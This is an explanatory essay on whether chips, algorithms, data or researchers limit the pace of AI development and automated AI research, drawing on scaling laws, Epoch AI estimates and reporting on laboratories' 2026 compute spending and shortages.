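# Compute as the limiting input to AI development, algorithmic progress and automated AI research

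## How compute, algorithms and data combine to produce an AI system

AI developers build systems such as ChatGPT from three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the calculation that specialised chips carry out. Algorithms are the methods that turn this calculation into a working model, and data is the text, images and other material that the model learns from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes exponential growth in all three.

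Researchers disagree about which input determines how fast AI advances. Some think it is hardware, because developers have more ideas than chips to test them on. On this view, progress would still depend on the supply of chips even if AI systems took over the research.

### Chips and the stages of development

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of one Nvidia H100 chip, would take about 16,000 years to do that many.

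Developers therefore link chips into clusters that work together on one run. The main training run of a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before the main run, researchers test ideas in experiments, which are mostly smaller trial runs whose weights nobody releases. Other staff collect and clean the data. Next, in pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The developer then builds the model into a product. Running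 a finished model is called inference. It also takes compute, and it takes more since the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference.

### What more compute buys

The quantity that pre-training reduces is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of training compute *C*, provided that the developer chooses the model size well and has enough data:

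$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each of them 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and estimated the constant *C*₀ at about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day then gives a loss of 2.66, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of an average choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Ten petaflop/s-days give 2.37, a hundred give 2.11 and a thousand give 1.88, which is equivalent to between six and seven equally likely tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The third tenfold increase takes 900 extra petaflop/s-days, compared with 9 for the first, and reduces the loss by less (0.23 against 0.29).

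Compute has to go somewhere, and a developer can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens therefore uses

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was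 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula behind this result contained a fitting error, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

$$\text{loss} = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The constant 1.82 represents the inherent unpredictability of text, which no amount of compute can remove. The formula puts Gopher's loss about 0.18 above that floor, with 0.13 of the excess due to having too little data. Chinchilla's excess is about 0.16, split nearly equally between limited data and limited model size. The corrected fit also agrees with the rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work, about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train on far more tokens per parameter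 on purpose, because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run.

These formulas are curves fitted to data and are reliable only near that data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula is poor at predicting the loss of large runs from small ones, and that it gets worse as the gap in compute widens. A small change in loss can also come with a large change in usefulness. The formula gives Chinchilla only a slightly lower loss than Gopher, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

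### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chinchilla used a better method to get a better model from the same compute, and algorithmic efficiency measures that kind of gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. As a simple illustration, they report that by 2026 algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700.

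Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer gets 4 times the chips, trains for as long as before, and finds methods that are 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute rises 12-fold, so the new model should perform like one trained with the old methods on 12 times the chips. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the loss falls by about 12%, compared with 7% from the extra chips alone.

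The product is convenient because it puts hardware and ideas on one scale, but a single number for efficiency can mislead, since some methods reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger runs. Bengio and colleagues point out that some algorithmic advances make qualitatively new capabilities possible, which "the same result for less" does not describe well. Their estimate of the rate of improvement ranges from 2 to 6 times a year, which shows how unsettled the measurement is.

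### How fast training compute and capability are growing

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, which would make training runs roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030 if it continued. Epoch AI gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6), equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months.

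Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33% to training for longer and 27% to better chips. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending more and training for longer. Training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of only about 1.5 a year since 2023.

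Neither FLOP nor loss measures what a model can do for its user. For that, researchers turn to benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The trouble with any single benchmark is that the best models soon score near 100% on it, and from then on it cannot tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

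$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a gentler slope, the same increase raises it only from 39% to 59%.

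The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A gain of that size is about enough to take a model from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The index's points have no natural unit, though, so saying that a model at 160 is twice as far ahead of 130 as one at 145 has no meaning outside the statistical fit. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job competently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

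### Three uses of compute in development

Developers use compute in three ways when they make a new model, so "compute limits AI progress" can mean at least three things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish training compute, used for the run that produces the model; experiment compute, used for trial runs that test ideas; and research inference, used to run AI systems that do research work. A shortage of each harms progress in a different way.

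A shortage of training compute directly limits how capable a developer's next model can be, even if the developer knows exactly how to build a better one. Research can make up for the shortage by producing better algorithms, because effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

Experiment compute matters one step earlier, in the search for new methods. A laboratory that runs short of it keeps the methods it has already found but finds new ones more slowly, because promising ideas have to wait to be tested. The laboratory can't easily use research to work around this shortage, because the shortage also slows the research it would need.

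A shortage of inference compute for research matters only once AI systems do much of the research. It then limits how many automated researchers a laboratory can run and how much reasoning each can do. The only equivalent limit in a laboratory with human staff is its payroll.

One could accept the claim for any one of these uses and deny it for the others. In practice, they all draw on the same supply of chips, as does serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on research inference, an important gap because automation would expand that use.

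### From scarce hardware to a limit on automated research

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the idea that compute matters more than ingenuity. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. His main examples are games. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and Sutton also finds it in speech recognition and computer vision.

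Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports less than people sometimes claim, because its argument depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper. Sutton remarks in passing that if the available computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A world with a fixed stock of chips and many excellent researchers is close to that case, so the essay can't settle what would happen there.

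The modern argument about automated research needs more than Sutton's history. It has three steps:

1. Hardware is the scarce input to AI development. Developers could make better systems if they had more of it, and they cannot get more quickly.
2. Hardware also produces algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute.
3. Automated researchers would therefore speed up progress only as far as the hardware allows.

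The argument depends mostly on the second step. Without it, a shortage of chips would be a reason to expect automation to matter a great deal, because AI systems would find better algorithms, those algorithms would yield more capable systems from the same chips, and those systems would find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and list experiment compute among the factors that could weaken it.

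If a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a month adds a thousand automated researchers and no chips, it will have far more proposals but still run 100 experiments of the same size. Progress speeds up only if the new researchers choose better experiments, learn more from each result, or find ways to answer the same questions with smaller runs. The third step assumes that these gains are modest, which the first two steps do not guarantee.

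## What it means for compute to be the binding input

The claim that chips hold back AI research is about how much faster a laboratory would find better methods if it had more chips. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, when nothing else changes, the marginal product of that input. Here the output is the rate of research progress, and the inputs are experiment compute and cognitive labour (the thinking, coding and planning that research takes).

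Comparing one more chip with one more researcher makes little sense, because the units differ. Percentages get around the problem. The binding input is the one for which a 10% increase would raise progress most, given the present amounts of the others. If *Y* is the rate of progress and *E* is experiment compute, the percentage gain in progress for each percent of extra compute is the elasticity

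$$\varepsilon_E = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial E} \times \frac{E}{Y}$$

Cognitive labour, *L*, has an elasticity of the same form, ε_L. Between these two inputs, compute binds when ε_E is the larger.

Compute is the binding input for a laboratory whose chips can run 100 experiments a month and whose researchers can design and interpret 120. With 10% more chips, the laboratory could run 110 experiments a month, but with 10% more researchers, or even twice as many, it would still run 100. With twice the chips and the same staff, it would run 120, and researchers would become the binding input.

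Real laboratories are less rigid than this. Researchers can make up for some missing chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, so doubling the staff would bring some gain. The size of that gain depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An input is binding only at given amounts of the others, and increasing it enough will make another input binding.

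### Claims that people confuse with it

One such claim is that compute drove most past progress. Peter Gostev of Arena AI, quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), thinks any new breakthrough in capability probably came from using more compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, and on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for 59% of the growth. But a 10% increase in either would raise effective compute by the same 10%, so compute accounts for more of the past growth only because it grew faster.

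Another is that compute takes the largest share of spending. It often does. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025. A large bill can reflect a large contribution to progress, but it can also reflect a high price or a bad purchase. If the laboratory in the example leased enough chips for 200 experiments, it would spend more on compute than before, but its researchers would be the constraint. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes companies that sign contracts for more capacity than they need, as a hedge, and startups that have had to resell what they didn't use.

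Physical scarcity is also a separate condition, in which buyers want more chips at the going price than sellers can supply. A laboratory can be short of an input that would make little difference to its progress. When chips are plentiful, compute might still be the input with the greatest effect on progress, but the laboratory would then buy more. Scarcity matters to the argument about automated research because it stops laboratories from buying more compute.

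### One laboratory and the whole field

A single laboratory can get more chips by outbidding another buyer. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month while training its own next model, according to its stock-market filing (quoted in Willison 2026). The deal adds no chips to the world, but it makes sense if additional chips are worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Higher prices explain some of that gap, and the two companies' rising share of the world's chips may explain the rest.

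If chip production stopped, one laboratory could still double its compute at its competitors' expense. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so all the leading laboratories could also expand together for a while. Once they had taken over that capacity, any further gain for one would be a loss for another, and the field could speed up only by doing better research with the chips it had. Compute would then be fixed, but whether it was binding would depend on how much 10% more chips would have added to progress, compared with 10% more research labour.

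Experienced researchers are also in limited supply in the short run. When OpenAI hires one from Google, OpenAI gains a researcher, but the field as a whole has no more than before.

Which input is binding also depends on the time horizon. In any given month, a laboratory's chips and staff are fixed, and it may have far too few of one relative to the other. Over a year or two it can correct the mix. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a laboratory plans well, the last dollar it spends on chips will add as much progress as the last dollar it spends on staff, and its budget will be the limit. The industry as a whole has to wait for new factories and power supplies, which bigger budgets can add only slowly.

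### What spending reveals

This account of a well-planned laboratory gives outsiders a way to estimate the elasticities. Let *p* be the price of a unit of compute and *w* the cost of a unit of labour. If a dollar spent on compute added more progress than a dollar spent on labour, the laboratory could do better by moving money from staff to chips. It should keep doing so until

$$\frac{\partial Y/\partial E}{p} = \frac{\partial Y/\partial L}{w}$$

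Rearranging this gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_E}{\varepsilon_L} = \frac{pE}{wL}$$

The right-hand side is spending on compute divided by spending on labour, so a cost-minimising firm spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes at the margin.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's 2024 figures suggests that compute was the binding input, but not by much. The company's documents projected $700 million for salaries, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*, and Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts its research compute at $1 billion, about 1.4 times as much. If the elasticities of progress with respect to compute and labour are in the same ratio, and doubling both inputs would double the rate of progress, the elasticities are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. Ten percent more compute would then have cost $100 million and raised the rate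 of progress by about 6%, while 10% more staff would have cost $70 million and raised it by about 4%.

The inference assumes that the laboratory can buy as much as it wants, which isn't true in a shortage. If suppliers ration chips, the last chip is worth more to the laboratory than it costs, so spending understates the importance of compute, possibly by a lot. The podcaster Dwarkesh notes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that in 2026 Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for chips, because leading developers need secure, large-scale capacity.

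AI companies pay their researchers partly in stock, which pushes the estimate the other way. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's expected loss of $5 billion for that year excluded equity-based compensation. If the salary figure also excludes it, labour cost more than $700 million and its weight was higher.

Slow adjustment can distort the ratio in either direction. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months were 329% higher than in the same period of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A company changing this fast probably doesn't have the ideal mix of chips and people on any given date. It also has costs that don't appear as salaries, such as the time existing staff spend training new colleagues.

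The accounts also don't fully separate research costs from other costs. The $1 billion for research compute is an amortised figure, which spreads a cost over several years, and OpenAI spent another $3 billion on what the reports call training compute. Since most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, much of that $3 billion probably paid for experiments too. The salaries cover more than research staff. Leaked accounts later put OpenAI's research and development spending for 2024 at $7.81 billion, according to TechSpot, far more than the $4.7 billion total of the earlier figures for salaries, research compute and training compute.

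The table gives compute's share of the combined weight under different assumptions, each of which changes the reported figures in one respect.

| Assumption | Compute ($ million) | Labour ($ million) | Weight of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as reported | 1,000 | 700 | 59% |
| Stock doubles the cost of staff | 1,000 | 1,400 | 42% |
| Rationed chips are worth twice their price | 2,000 | 700 | 74% |
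| All training compute counts as experiments | 4,000 | 700 | 85% |

A range from 42% to 85% is too wide to settle which input was binding at OpenAI in 2024, though both clearly mattered. The method also works only for small changes. Spending shares show the effect of 10% more labour, but not what would happen if AI systems multiplied labour a thousandfold.

### The shortage of 2026

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age and better ones replace them, but in 2026 rents rose. The rental price of an H100, a chip that is still heavily used though by some counts two generations old, rose 60% in a year on one-year contracts, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported by the Wall Street Journal. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing rises since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for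 the newer H200 and 120% for the B200. The two sources show increases of different sizes because they cover different contracts and periods.

Suppliers and developers also rationed capacity. An earlier Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, reports that Anthropic limited customers' use at peak hours and that OpenAI closed its video application Sora, partly to free up chips. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects for lack of compute. The cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one.

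Inside the laboratories, people use arguments and influence to compete for chips. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to the Hindustan Times article. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, has expressed frustration that so little compute goes to long-term research.

The best-known case is Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his startup, and he became a co-leader of its Gemini models. Less than two years later, the Wall Street Journal reports, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards and leads research on model architecture there, according to the Hindustan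 Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

The reporting gives only the order of events, which does not establish that he left because of the cut. Financial Express' *‘Only took 10 years’* noted at the time that he had given no public reason. Even if the cut was the reason, the case would show only that extra chips mattered a great deal to one team. Google still had those chips, and the other project may have made better use of them. The episode is also evidence of how much laboratories will pay for a single researcher.

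In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Use can't outgrow capacity for long, so the gap has to close through higher prices, limits on customers, or a shift of chips from other work to serving customers. They warn that the two rates are difficult to compare directly, and the estimate is the researchers' own view, not a formal finding of Epoch AI. Supply may be growing a little faster than they thought. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

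### Why the supply of chips grows slowly

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. By November, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. But it expects to incur only half of that before December 2030, and some of the chips will not arrive until 2028 or later. In the short run, even a rich laboratory can add chips only at a steep price. For capacity it could use at once, Anthropic made $5 billion of short-term commitments in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and this was the main reason for its operating loss that quarter.

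Dwarkesh estimates that the compute available to a leading laboratory roughly triples each year, and he splits the growth into three factors:

$$1.4 \times 1.2 \times 1.8 \approx 3$$

Better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 to the annual growth in compute. New fabrication plants contribute 1.2, and Dwarkesh expects this to stay low until at least 2030 because the plants depend on a limited supply of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The largest factor, 1.8, comes from AI companies taking over advanced production that used to go to other devices. AI already uses about 60% of the output of one leading process, N3, and he expects the share to reach 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take over. With only the other two factors, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. The numbers are rough, since Dwarkesh wrote the post in two hours as an experiment,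 but AI companies can't keep increasing their share of production indefinitely.

A finished chip still needs memory, a building and electricity. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia lists chip manufacturing, power, grid connections, memory and other components among the limits. A data centre needs all of these, so after one shortage ends, another may become the limit. Construction takes years and often meets regulatory and political opposition. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Wall Street Journal that developers have cancelled many announced projects or built much less than planned.

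The supply of chips is still growing quickly by the standards of most industries, but demand is growing faster. In an older forecast, Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Customers and researchers use the same chips

Most of the evidence for a shortage concerns customers. They pay the rising rents indirectly, they run into usage limits, and their tokens make up the demand that Emberson and Sevilla measured. A sceptic can fairly object that a shortage of compute for serving customers does not show a shortage for research, which might have all the compute it can use.

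A common argument is that an AI laboratory's customers and researchers draw on the same chips. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. A chip that runs an experiment can't serve a customer at the same time, so the cost of the experiment includes the revenue the laboratory gives up. When customers will pay more, every experiment becomes more expensive, even on chips the laboratory already has.

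Anthropic's accounts support this reply, but the shortage fell on customers rather than on research. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share of compute that served paying customers fell from 44% to at most 27%, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, to at least $5.9 billion. Customers paid $16.3 billion for services that cost Anthropic $2.4 billion to provide, or nearly $7 for each dollar of cost, and the company could not meet all the demand. If Anthropic could have sold the use of its research chips at anything like that rate and kept them for research anyway, its managers must have valued research compute well above its price.

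However, the average overstates what Anthropic gave up. The next customer might have paid less than existing ones, and some of the research used chips that customers didn't need at the time. Axios reports that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. The $5.9 billion also combines experiments, final training runs and staff use of Claude, which is partly a form of research labour. Anthropic doesn't disclose the breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether 10% more compute for experiments would have achieved more than a 10% increase in researchers.

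## Data, ideas and talent as rival constraints

A laboratory with all the chips it wanted could still run short of training text, ideas for better methods, or people who can produce such ideas. Any of these might limit AI development more than hardware does.

### The stock of human text

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Chip factories can keep adding compute, but people write new text at a fairly steady pace. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

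Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first projected that demand would exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026 (Fortune, 2024). Their 2024 revision started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can use only 10% to 40% of this text without harming the model, but they can train on the usable part several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

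The largest datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. They would have to grow 40-fold to use up the stock, which would take

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

That gives a median projection of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training a model on all of this text at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

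The projected date for running out of training text moved from 2026 to 2028 because researchers learned to use more of the web, though the web had grown little. Epoch AI credits the findings that carefully filtered web text works better than people had assumed and that models can train on the same text several times without much loss of quality.

The 2024 projection is still the usual reference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on it for their claim that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view, that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from each token. If that is right, better algorithms let developers do more with the same text, just as they let them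 do more with the same chips.

### Turning compute into data

Developers can also use compute to make up for a shortage of text. The simplest way is to train on the same text again, but the standard formulas can't be used to estimate how much this helps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that they treat a repeated token the same as a new one.

Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same small dataset of 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, too many passes made the models fit the training text too closely, and their loss on new text rose. The team fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training. Loss then kept falling as models grew, but the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Training many models separately and averaging their predictions lowered that floor to 3.27. The team estimates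 that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of methods. Compute can therefore replace text only up to a limit, which depends on the algorithm.

Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that models benefit from more passes through the same data when trained in smaller batches. A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, smaller batches raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20, and further changes raised it to 32. However, smaller batches require many more adjustments, which have to happen one after another, so more chips would shorten training only a little. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could take over 20 years to get near its best result. A developer would stop much earlier and accept a worse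 model. Both studies used tiny datasets by commercial standards, so their gains may not carry over to large models.

A model can also generate its own training material, but unchecked text may contain the model's mistakes, which the next model then learns. In mathematics and coding, developers avoid this with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Chan and colleagues credit recent progress in these fields to synthetic data and fast feedback of this kind.

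ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) records a talk that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave at a Beijing conference in January 2026. Tang said users had found that the company's GLM-4.5 model could not write a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*. Zhipu then collected many programming environments, in which a model can run and test its code, and used them to train the model further. Tang says that, as a result, the model scored very well on a standard coding benchmark.

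Developers can use more compute to make up for a shortage of data by having a model attempt problems many times and keeping the correct solutions. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. One correct solution then takes an average of a million tokens, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 running at its peak rate could perform in a little over three minutes. A developer with twice as many chips can collect twice as many solutions in the same time.

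It works much less well when no program can grade the output. No automatic test can establish that an essay is persuasive or a business plan is sound. In biology, a test may exist but take weeks because cells need time to grow, and Chan and colleagues expect progress there to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is more optimistic, according to an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting translated by Momentum Works (2026). When an investor asked whether training on human data would limit AI to what humans already know, Liang replied that the Go program AlphaGo had played a move no human had ever seen. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the example supports his view only for tasks with an equally clear result.

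For other tasks, developers pay people to write and grade examples. Liang says in the transcript that half of DeepSeek, including half of its core researchers, is labelling data. He also says that this work takes time, and that neither money nor chips determine how fast it can expand. Elsewhere in the meeting, he complains that DeepSeek can't afford to label data on the American scale, which partly contradicts this. On either account, more chips would not have solved the problem. This is the best evidence that data can be the binding input for part of AI development.

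AI research has fast automatic checks. An AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the loss falls. Each check is an experiment that uses compute, so data is a weaker constraint relative to compute in automated AI research than in a field like biology, where more chips can't provide the missing feedback.

### Copying an idea and copying a chip

Economists call something non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Algorithms are non-rival. Google could use the transformer just as well after it published the design in 2017 and other laboratories adopted it. A chip running one company's experiment, by contrast, can't run another's at the same time.

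A more recent example is multi-head latent attention, a change to the transformer that DeepSeek published in 2024. It uses 5% to 13% as much memory as the common design, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with Liang. A competitor could adopt the method by reading the paper, but could not get DeepSeek's chips that way.

If ideas spread quickly, all the leading laboratories will have similar methods, and the one with the most chips should build the best models. This is a good argument that compute determines which laboratory leads, but it does not show that compute limits the whole field. If researchers everywhere ran out of new ideas, the laboratory with the most chips would still be ahead, but additional researchers with new ideas might advance the field far more than additional chips would.

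Ideas also spread less freely than the argument assumes. Leading American developers keep most of their models closed, and their staff know things that nobody has written down. Liang said in the 2024 interview that technology has no secrets but copying it takes time and money. He thought closed models gave only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's know-how. Multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, but a team spent months making it work. Rivals who read the paper could skip many of the failed attempts but would still need people able to make the method work in their own systems.

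Liang also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute because their methods were weaker. Poorer model design and training accounted for a factor of two, and learning less from their data for another factor of two. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, the range that Bengio and colleagues give, a fourfold gap equals nine months to two years of progress. The delay may have shortened since then. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the Beijing conference that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can basically reproduce it within "a few months or some period of time". Secrets and know-how can therefore protect a lead, but probably for less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

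### Paying for the best researchers

Perhaps AI development depends most on the few people who produce the important ideas. Google paid $2.7 billion for Noam Shazeer, money that could have bought many chips instead. Smaller companies also pay a lot for talent. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek recruits from China's top universities and offers pay comparable to that of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These companies would be wasting their money if researchers were interchangeable and only chips mattered.

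However, a shortage of chips is also a reason to pay researchers more. OpenAI's research compute cost about $1 billion in 2024. A researcher whose decisions made that compute 10% more productive would be worth about $100 million a year to the company. With a compute budget of $10 billion, the same skill would be worth $1 billion. High pay therefore suggests that good judgement and compute are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, but we can't infer from it which one limits progress.

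Pay also reflects a researcher's value to one company, which includes keeping that person away from competitors. Keeping researchers away from competitors does not benefit the field as a whole.

DeepSeek's staff are evidence on both sides. Liang said in 2024 that there were "no wizards" behind its V2 model, whose team consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, none of them recruited back from abroad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the same work that DeepSeek had hired unfathomable geniuses. Both could be right, since new graduates from the best universities may be exceptional without being famous. In the 2026 transcript, Liang predicts that the shortage of AI talent will pass, because a new industry usually trains enough people in two or three years. That seems plausible for competent engineers, but less so for the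 rare people whom companies pay the most, because no one knows how to train them on purpose.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

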